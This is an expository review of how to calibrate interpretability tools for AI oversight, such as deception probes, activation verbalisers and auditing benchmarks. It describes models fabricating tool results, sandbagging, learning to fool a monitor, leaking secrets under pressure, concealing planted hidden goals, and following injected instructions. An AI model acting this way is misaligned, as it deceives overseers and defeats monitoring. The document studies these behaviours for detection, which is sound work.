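Researchers could already calibrate claims about the text using labelled examples. They would need descriptions of many texts, a true-or-false label for each claim, and a record of how often each claim recurred and how much deleting it hurt reconstruction.

The result would depend on the kind of claim. Suppose 40% of true claims recur at five or more of the nine earlier tokens, but 10% of false ones do. Both figures are invented, as is the starting share for hidden goals in the last row. Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities.

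| Kind of claim | True before counting repetitions | True if the claim recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Theme of the text | 64% | 88% |
| Detail in the text | 24% | 56% |
| Hidden goal | 2% | 8% |

A claim about the theme is fairly likely to be true at a level of repetition where a claim about a hidden goal is still improbable, so a single recalibration curve for all claims would be overconfident about the kinds that are rarely true.

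Explanations from ten adjacent tokens are also not ten independent pieces of evidence. The tokens' activations share most of the same context, and the same verbaliser describes them all, so a tendency it learned from Claude's guesses could recur at every token. Themes persist across more tokens than details do, so a claim may be repeated partly because it is general. To find out, researchers would have to check whether repetition still predicts truth among claims of the same kind.

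An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, so she mainly needs probabilities for claims about the model's processing. Labels for those claims are harder to get. Some can come from rerunning the model, as in the test with hints, and others from models with planted secrets. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled words for their activation oracles, but one-word answers are easy to grade. For an NLA, someone would have to decide whether a passage such as "known reward model biases" counts as finding the planted motive.

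Bazzani and Mossing created another source of labels by giving Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it, and checked whether NLA descriptions indicated an invention. About 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts also indicated one. The labels show that the model invented the result, but not that it represented the result as invented. Results also varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

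Experiments that change a model's activations can supply labels for causal claims. In one, the system prompt offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, converted the difference into a vector and added it to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, which supports the claim that the activation influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld note that the result doesn't show whether the activation was a belief about the reward or something else, such as a representation of the instructions.

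Dingeto proposes making the labels easier to obtain by changing the model under study. Small classifiers added during training help keep chosen facts readable from the model's activations, so a separate probe can later check the verbaliser's claims about them. In a version of Pythia-160M trained this way, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The check covers only facts that someone chose in advance, and a developer can't add it to a finished model without further training. It also shows only that the activation contains a fact, not that the model uses it. In one of Dingeto's tests, replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour.

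## Deception probes when the correct labels are uncertain

A deception probe should be one of the easier interpretability tools to calibrate because it produces a single score for a single question, whereas an NLA's output can contain several claims about one activation. A researcher can collect responses labeled honest or deceptive and use the labels to convert the probe's scores into probabilities. But the responses are hard to label correctly, because researchers often can't tell whether a model's false statement was an attempt to deceive.

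### Training on honest and deceptive instructions

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe for deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in early 2025. The researcher takes a simple statement, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal, and supplies it as the model's response to two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. She records the activations for each token of the response except the last five, so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true. The response is the same in both cases, so the difference in activations comes from the instruction.

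A logistic regression then learns a weight for each number in the activation *h*:

- raw score *x* = *w* · *h* + *b*
- probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

This is the probability that the model received the deceptive prompt, in training data where half the prompts were deceptive. But a user wants to know the probability that a response she has just received is deceptive.

### From a raw score to a probability

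Platt scaling adjusts the curve using labelled responses that the probe hasn't seen. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the formula as

calibrated probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*Ax* + *B*))

The analyst chooses the *A* and *B* that make the observed labels most probable. The values *A* = −1 and *B* = 0 give the original curve. Suppose the best fit is instead *A* = −0.5 and *B* = 1.

| Raw score | Original probability | After Platt scaling |
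|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |

The method keeps the responses in the same order, so it suits scores that rank responses well but are miscalibrated, as *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes.

If the probe separates a small sample perfectly, the best fit would push every probability to 0 or 1. The analyst can prevent this by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme targets, (*N*₊ + 1) ÷ (*N*₊ + 2) for the *N*₊ deceptive responses and 1 ÷ (*N*₋ + 2) for the *N*₋ honest ones. With 20 deceptive and 80 honest responses, the targets are about 0.95 and 0.01.

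Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, measured how much this helps. Their probes detected wrong answers to medical exam questions, not deception, in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote each question in four styles, such as textbook prose and clinical notes. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and style, Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, cut it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small calibration sample. Each test used about 100 statements in ten bins. Even a perfectly calibrated probe would typically have a measured error of around 0.1 on a test that small, so much of the error left after Platt scaling may be noise.

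### High AUROCs and false alarms

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on responses in which a model concealed insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately did badly on a test). According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC above 0.96. But it also flagged some completely honest responses, and later researchers found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

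In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. The probe seems to respond partly to the subject of deception, or to a situation that encourages it.

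Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten datasets with Gemma-2-9B. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. When they trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore had enough information to separate the labels, but the standard probe had learned a different distinction. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in AUROC among 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of layer or training facts. Two probes called "deception probes" may therefore detect different things.

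*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested probes of this kind on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.862 for separating true from false answers when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. The AUROC fell to 0.438 when true and false answers followed the same prompt, which gave the model a persona that contradicts the facts. It was 0.170 on a dataset where true answers tended to go against the instructions, so the probe usually ranked true and false answers in the wrong order. A version trained on role-play scenarios scored higher on the same three tests, with 0.941, 0.819 and 0.393. Much of the apparent lie detection in the first test came from differences between the prompts.

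### Why deceptive responses are hard to label

Better training data might fix these errors, but researchers would still need trustworthy examples to show that it had. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to achieve something. This kind of deception matters most for safety because a model that deceives strategically could also work around behavioural tests.

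One obstacle to labelling deception is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. A model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the two copies for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The summarising model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model has reason to believe about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes.

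Role-play also makes it hard to label a response as deceptive. In MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also wrote stage directions such as "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". MASK would label this response dishonest, although an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to fool the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written the MASK prompts, it often named an AI researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have led Gemini to this answer, so the answer is weak evidence of how it had interpreted the prompt earlier. The same doubt applies to the insider trading test, where the model plays a trading bot called Alpha.

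In another case, a user demands a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question and says that the correct answer would help him build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, followed by a statement that the error was deliberate. A labelling rule based only on the letter would count this as deception, even though the response disclosed the error to the user.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. If Gemini still believes it is Gemini, its claim to be Qwen is a lie. Telling the model to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity after a MASK scenario, but it was very hard to get Gemini to drop its claim after the Qwen prompt. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief, and note that Gemini did revert if the prompt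 had said "Pretend you are Qwen". That contrast fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because an instruction to pretend already implies that the pretence can end.

Even simple labelling rules can miss lies. In one MASK scenario, church staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they know of any rodents. The model admits to a minor problem but invents a pest control company and claims the rodents stay away from the sanctuary. MASK labels the response honest because it checks only whether the model denied that the staff knew. A language model that read the whole transcript labelled it deceptive. The two methods often disagreed on other responses too.

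### Attempts to get around the problem

Researchers could train a probe to detect any statement that the model knows to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception. But the label still depends on what the model believes, so the Qwen case is just as unclear. It is also uncertain whether a fictional character's line counts as a falsehood.

Labels can also come from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is in little doubt, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models. Future models may be able to deceive without writing down a plan. This method labels every deceptive response without a written plan "honest", so a probe might learn to detect written talk of deception instead of deception itself, and testing it against the same labels wouldn't reveal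 the mistake.

Another approach is to fine-tune a model to hold a particular belief or to lie about it. Researchers then have to check whether the training worked, using the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model. The training may also have produced only a reflex. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect behaviour, such as when a model has learned the user's gender and adapts its answers accordingly but won't reveal it. Agents that use tools offer similar evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say. But behaviour in realistic tasks usually has more possible explanations than behaviour in a simple test.

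Finally, a probe trained on simple lies may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but point out that nobody can check it without examples of strategic deception. Transfer would also require the two kinds of deception to share something inside the model, and the reflexes behind simple lies may each have their own mechanism.

One suggested test needs no label for each statement. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and only one has access to the detector. If that model wins more often, the detector is probably useful. The win rate wouldn't show whether 80% of the statements the detector scored at 80% were lies, so it couldn't be used to calibrate the detector.

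### Calibration to imperfect labels

Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 responses, and 80 of them have the label "deceptive". Suppose also that 30 of those 80 are only role-play, while 5 of the 20 responses labelled honest are strategic deception that the labelling rule missed. The true share is

(share labelled deceptive × share of those labels that are right) + (share labelled honest × share of those labels that are wrong)

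which is 0.80 × 0.625 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 55%. The probe is perfectly calibrated to its labels, but 80% is far too high as a probability of strategic deception. If role-play counts as deception, the true share is 85%, so the disagreement over role-play alone moves the answer by 30 percentage points. Collecting more responses with the same labelling rule would only narrow the interval around 80%. A Gaussian process probe has the same limitation, since it can report that it has too few examples but not that their labels are wrong.

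Analysts can correct for labelling errors if they can recheck a random sample with a better method, but they don't have a better method for strategic deception.

The same problem affects any probe whose labels come from a language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes calibration curves for probes that detect conversations with serious consequences. On most of its datasets, the probes gave lower probabilities than GPT-4o's labels implied. The probes may have been too cautious, or GPT-4o may have called too many conversations high-stakes. In either case, Platt scaling would raise the probabilities, and the results would estimate the chance that GPT-4o labels a conversation high-stakes.

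Wrong labels also distort the AUROC. The lowest result in Natarajan and colleagues' tests, 0.374, was on part of MASK, so wrong labels may explain some of the apparent failure.

### Probes on new kinds of data

Platt scaling, like conformal prediction, assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to three other deception datasets. The AUROC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 when it wrote a report about its trades, and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes trained on the new datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the relevant information.

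They then split the role-play activations into their 100 main directions of variation, and a language model judged from example texts which directions expressed a contrast general enough to apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated directions had an AUROC of 0.881 on the trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The study measured ranking and did not test calibration. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and the researchers removed the responses it had marked as ambiguous, so the AUROCs don't cover the cases in which a user would most need a trustworthy probability.

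Mishra and colleagues tested their medical probes separately on several kinds of new questions. The average AUROC was 0.775 on new textbook-style questions. It fell by about 0.03 for medical specialties missing from the training data, 0.10 for other writing styles, and 0.12 and 0.21 for questions from two other exam collections. Rewording questions from the harder collection to look like the training questions didn't help. They measured calibration for the different writing styles but only ranking for the other collections. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles. A probability curve fitted to one style could therefore be badly wrong for another, and recalibration can't restore ranking accuracy that a probe has lost.

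A probe with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate when the false-alarm rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), GLM-4.7-Flash read records of tasks carried out by Gemini agents, and a probe on GLM's activations detected falsified results with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the records with falsification when the cutoff flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it flagged 1%. Because the activations came from the model that read the records, these results do not measure what the Gemini agents represented. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of different types of lies, uses AUROC as its main measure and leaves the trade-off with false alarms to later work.

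### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

The clearest evidence on how error rates change comes from a task with more dependable labels. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts could label many of these prompts by reading them, without deciding what a model believes. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and chose each probe's cutoff using other short prompts. They then applied the same cutoffs to prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which computer code surrounded a request.

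| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

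The plain average fails because the code outweighs the attack. If 1,000 tokens of a request score 5 and 899,000 tokens of code score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for code alone. Using only the highest scores avoids this, but any of the many harmless tokens can then trigger a false alarm. The ten-token window is a compromise between the two, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further experiments. Training on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources. With the window, the selected probe still missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation.

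The paper reports error rates at fixed cutoffs and doesn't measure calibration. But in the first row, almost every long attack scored below the cutoff, so a probability curve fitted to short prompts would give these attacks the same low probabilities as harmless short prompts with the same scores. Kramár and colleagues discovered these misses because they could create long attacks with known labels. A deception probe could miss strategic deception just as often, and without examples with trustworthy labels, its developers couldn't measure its miss rate.

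## How uncertain interpretability evidence should enter oversight decisions

Anyone who uses a probe as an alarm has to choose a cutoff. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues chose the cutoffs that minimised a weighted sum of errors, with the most weight on false alarms on harmless traffic. Decision theory gives a general rule for such choices, which requires a probability and a measure of how bad false alarms and misses are.

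### When to act on a flag

Suppose a tool flags an output that has probability *p* of being deceptive. Blocking an honest output costs *C*FA, the cost of a false alarm, and letting a deceptive one through costs *C*M, the cost of a miss. On average, blocking costs (1 − *p*) × *C*FA and letting the output through costs *p* × *C*M. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C*FA ÷ (*C*FA + *C*M)

The threshold for acting is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and one sixth, or about 17%, if a miss is five times as bad.

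Now suppose 1% of outputs are deceptive, and the tool flags 90% of those and 1% of honest outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so a flagged output has a 48% chance of being deceptive. If the tool instead flags 5% of honest outputs, there are 495 false alarms and that chance falls to 15%. The table shows how much the chance also depends on the base rate, the share of outputs that are deceptive.

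| Base rate | Chance of deception after a flag, 1% false alarms | Chance of deception after a flag, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 2% |
| 1% | 48% | 15% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% |

With a threshold of 17% and a base rate of 1%, the user should block an output flagged by the first tool but not one flagged by the second, although both tools catch the same share of deceptive outputs.

The same calculation is shorter with odds:

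odds after a flag = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is 90 for the first tool and 18 for the second. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so a flag from the second tool gives odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of 15%.

A developer can estimate the likelihood ratio from labelled examples, but the base rate and the consequences of errors depend on where someone uses the tool. Even a well-calibrated probe can therefore give the wrong probability in a new setting. In the training data for the standard deception probe, half the prompts ask for deception, so a calibrated score of 95% on such data corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. Where only 1% of outputs are deceptive, the same score means a 16% chance of deception. This conversion assumes that scores for honest outputs have the same distribution in both settings,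 and likewise for deceptive outputs, but tests of deception probes on new data make that doubtful.

Users rarely know these rates exactly, and nobody can measure a detection rate for strategic deception without trustworthy labels. But a rough figure may be enough. With a base rate of 1% and a false alarm rate of 1%, a flag passes the 17% threshold if the tool detects at least 20% of deceptive outputs. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the tool would have to detect 99% of them. The base rate then also has to be estimated more precisely, because raising it from 1% to 1.1% lowers the required detection rate to 90%.

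### Reviewing a case or stopping an agent

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tests a probe that uses an AI agent's activations to predict whether it is about to leak a secret. Another agent presses it for up to 20 rounds to reveal something its operator has told it to keep secret, such as a deploy token, and the probe makes a prediction before each reply or action. On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of steps in episodes where the agent never leaked. Only 24% of its flags were correct. Bayes' rule gives the same figure for a likelihood ratio of 15 and a base rate of 38 leaks in 1,825 steps.

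If a flag sends one step to a reviewer, about three in four reviews will find no leak, which may be acceptable. If a flag stops the agent, the user needs to know how many episodes without a leak contain at least one flag. These episodes had a median of 23 steps, so if each step had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of them would be stopped. The actual figure was 59%, because flags tended to occur in the same episodes. A cutoff strict enough to stop only about one in twenty of these episodes caught 10 of the 38 leaks.

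The probe also responds to disclosure more than to rule-breaking. Right after the agent read the secret, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures, including those the operator allowed. An operator who permits some sharing would therefore get more false alarms than the test suggests.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that a high AUROC doesn't show that a probe makes a usable alarm. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that puts malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. A probe predicted whether the agent would follow them in a given attempt, and its AUROC was 0.92. Gao then grouped ten attempts at each task and chose a cutoff meant to raise false alarms on at most 5% of tasks. At that cutoff, the probe flagged none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the instructions at least once.

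Grouping attempts by task makes the limit stricter, because a 5% rate per attempt would mean about 40% per task if the attempts were independent. Cutoffs can also fail on new tasks. Gao set one for at most 10% false alarms on AgentDojo, but it produced 18.7%.

A user who picks the probe with the highest AUROC may get the worse alarm. When Gao trained a refusal predictor to do well at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the cutoff set for a 10% false-alarm rate it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt for a 5% limit failed, so the example shows only that AUROC and performance at a given cutoff can move in opposite directions.

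Setting a strict cutoff also requires a minimum amount of data. Suppose a developer uses the highest score among *m* safe tasks as the cutoff. If more than 5% of all safe tasks would exceed it, the chance that none of the *m* did is less than 0.95^*m*. That bound drops below 5% at *m* = 59, so the developer needs at least 59 independent safe tasks to certify a cutoff at that level. Another of Gao's tests had only 23, and the procedure correctly did not set a cutoff.

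For some decisions, reviewers need only a ranking. If they have time for 100 transcripts a day, they can read the 100 with the highest probe scores, and recalibrating the probe wouldn't change the list. But they need probabilities to decide whether 100 is enough, or whether to stop an agent before anyone has read the transcript.

### Combining tools and paying for another test

A flag from the tool with a 5% false alarm rate means a 15% chance of deception, just below the threshold, so a second test could change the decision. If a second probe has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first tool's, the likelihood ratios multiply to 18 × 18, or 324. Two flags then mean a 77% chance of deception.

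Independence is unlikely if both probes read the same activations. An honest answer about deception, for example, could set off both. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much errors overlap when probes on two different language models judge whether the same claims are true. If the probes have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

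chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For one standard type of probe, the correlation between errors (ρ) averaged 0.28. If both error rates are 5%, this correlation raises the chance of a shared error from 0.25%, the figure for independent errors, to 1.6%. Two probes on the same model may share even more errors. On average, the probes disagreed on only about 40% of the cases that the more accurate one got wrong.

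The table applies this correlation to false alarms and misses in the deception example. The last column gives the second test's maximum value after the first flag, as a multiple of the loss from a false alarm.

| Errors of the second probe | Chance of deception if both flag | Value of the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 77% | 0.65 |
| Correlated at 0.28 | 35% | 0.45 |
| Identical to the first | 15% | 0 |

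Without a second test, letting the output through has the lowest expected harm, 0.154 × 5, or 0.77 false alarms. An independent second probe would miss 10% of deceptive outputs and wrongly block 5% of honest ones, which would lower the expected harm by 0.65, to 0.12. A test has no value if none of its possible results would change the decision. For instance, if the chance of deception is 1% and a positive result would raise it only to 5%, the user would let the output through either way.

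Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the share of false claims that both probes accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, this share was slightly higher across families than within them.

They also describe a way to find some shared errors without labels. An auditor gives both probes a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both probes accept both claims, they must both be wrong about one of them. On three datasets, this method caught between 5% and 39% of the shared errors. In most of the rest, at least one probe accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer.

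Developers already run further tests selectively. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and send the cases in between, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. A cheaper combination still made fewer errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

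*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses a probe to screen every conversation for attempts to get around a model's safety rules. Suspicious conversations go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separately trained text classifier. The first stage can have a high false-alarm rate because the second can correct its mistakes. In a trial on real traffic, the whole system flagged 0.05% of conversations for refusal, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. The probe and the text classifier worked better together than either did alone, which suggests that their errors differ.

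In Raghav's experiment, adding a text-based detector to the probe didn't help. Stopping the agent only when both raised a flag caught at most 9 of the 38 leaks, one fewer than the probe alone at the same rate of wrongly stopped episodes. Both used the same input. Raghav recommends giving the second reviewer different information, such as the agent's drafted reply. Gao adds that a model computes its activations from its input, so a perfect reader of the full input would learn nothing more from the activations. Real monitors are far from perfect, and a probe can still be useful because it takes little compute and finds patterns that they miss.

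### Leads for an investigation

An investigator looking for hypotheses often doesn't need probabilities, because she can check each lead by other means. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools supply good leads. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

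The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. Whether interpretability tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger kind.

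Some tools helped a great deal in particular cases. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chat, in 8 with a feature dictionary and in 14 with an activation oracle. But tools that produced relevant evidence often failed to improve the result, and Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons:

- The investigator often ignored a tool. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the attempts that offered it.
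- Noisy evidence led it astray. Pushing a model's activations towards honesty made the model confess to faults it didn't have, and the overall success rate with this tool was only 22.3%.
- It failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the dictionary showed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding.

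Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the researchers expect that the gap may narrow as investigators improve. Still, the results show that bad leads waste an investigator's limited effort. Even a rough ranking of leads by reliability would help. In tests with secret words, confidence scores from activation oracles have separated right answers from wrong ones well enough to provide such a ranking.

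### How auditors read uncertain evidence

A reader can also accept internal evidence too easily. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The passages and instructions stayed the same, but the additional evidence varied. Some packages contained notes on the text, and others contained "white-box" evidence, such as dictionary features active in another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the passage. As a control, Yoo also supplied white-box evidence from a different passage without telling Qwen. Human reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

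| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| White-box evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| White-box evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

White-box evidence alone made the reports less useful and their claims less closely tied to the passage. Adding it to the notes made the reports slightly more useful, but the combined package was much larger, with about 23 items instead of three. Notes alone scored low on misuse partly because those packages had no internal evidence to misuse. The task also favours notes on the text, since the answer is in the passage. An audit of a model's hidden goals would depend more on internal evidence.

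The results with mismatched evidence are more worrying. Of those 60 reports, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, so a reader who checked only the conclusions would have noticed nothing wrong. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor cited 93% of the dictionary features it received when they belonged to the passage and 96% when they didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so a citation was no evidence that the feature was relevant.

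Studies of people have found related problems. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports that when a blood-cell classifier was wrong, five medical experts agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses, although they could see its uncertainty score. But the score indicated low uncertainty in half of those 30 responses, so it may have caused some of the mistakes. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports that people accepted an inaccurate system more readily if they could interpret or challenge its reasoning.

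The form of an explanation can also affect how much people rely on a system. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that people relied on a system more when its explanations gave ranges of values than when it gave no explanation, but the effect disappeared when the experimenters hid key information. Greater reliance is an improvement only if the system is right. None of these studies involved claims about a language model's internals, so they are indirect evidence about how an auditor would react to "80% likely to be a deception feature".

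### When a tool finds nothing

A tool's silence has a likelihood ratio as well:

(1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

For the tool with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, this ratio is about 0.1, so an output without a flag has a 0.1% chance of being deceptive instead of 1%. The missing flag is useful evidence, but searches for hidden goals have much lower detection rates. In Anthropic's test with a planted motive, an auditor using a natural language autoencoder succeeded in at most 15% of attempts. If someone puts the chance that a model has a hidden goal at 10%, one failed search with a 15% success rate lowers it only to 8.6%, assuming the search never reports a goal that isn't there. At the best success rate in *AuditBench*, 58%, it would fall to 4.5%.

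Repeating the search may add little, because failures tend to recur for the same behaviours. Using chat alone, the investigator in *AuditBench* found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but almost never found a model's habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Detection rates for planted behaviours may also be too optimistic because, as Sheshadri and colleagues note, behaviours from narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop less directly. And since every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

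### Confidence in safety cases

Developers can present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves. They examined the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim holds only if all seven of its parts hold. If the parts are independent, the probability of the claim is the product of their probabilities, so 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. If a safety case needs an interpretability finding that has 90% confidence, confidence in the whole argument can be at most 90%.

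With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main pieces of evidence, multiplying the probabilities of all seven parts gave about 20%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each part and subtracts the total from 1. This gives a lower limit on the combined probability even if the parts depend on each other, and here that limit was zero.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that thorough arguments score lower in these calculations, because each additional part that is in any doubt lowers the total. They suggest supporting a claim with several different arguments, which can raise confidence if they rely on different mechanisms. Interpretability could supply one of these arguments and behavioural tests another. How much interpretability added would depend on how often both methods fail on the same model.

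The probabilities are hard to obtain. The researchers asked a panel of language models to estimate the probability that various objections to the safety case hold. The panel gave 71% for the objection that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points over ten runs. That small spread shows only that the estimate is repeatable. The panel was better calibrated than predictions from the website Metaculus on a selected set of forecasting questions, but objections to a safety case are a different kind of question.

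*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that causing such harm would require both great stealth and awareness of its situation, and that the model had done poorly on tests of these abilities. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the reasoning behind a likelihood ratio. They didn't publish ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

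The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini does poorly on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in use. One reason was that DeepMind hadn't shown that the model was performing as well as it could. An interpretability tool that reliably detected deliberate underperformance could strengthen this part of the case, but only if its developers had measured how often the tool misses it.

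Without that rate, nobody can say how much a negative result should reassure a regulator. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's argument in a worked example, doesn't give an overall confidence figure either, because its safety case was still too immature and nobody had yet gathered the evidence for its new parts.
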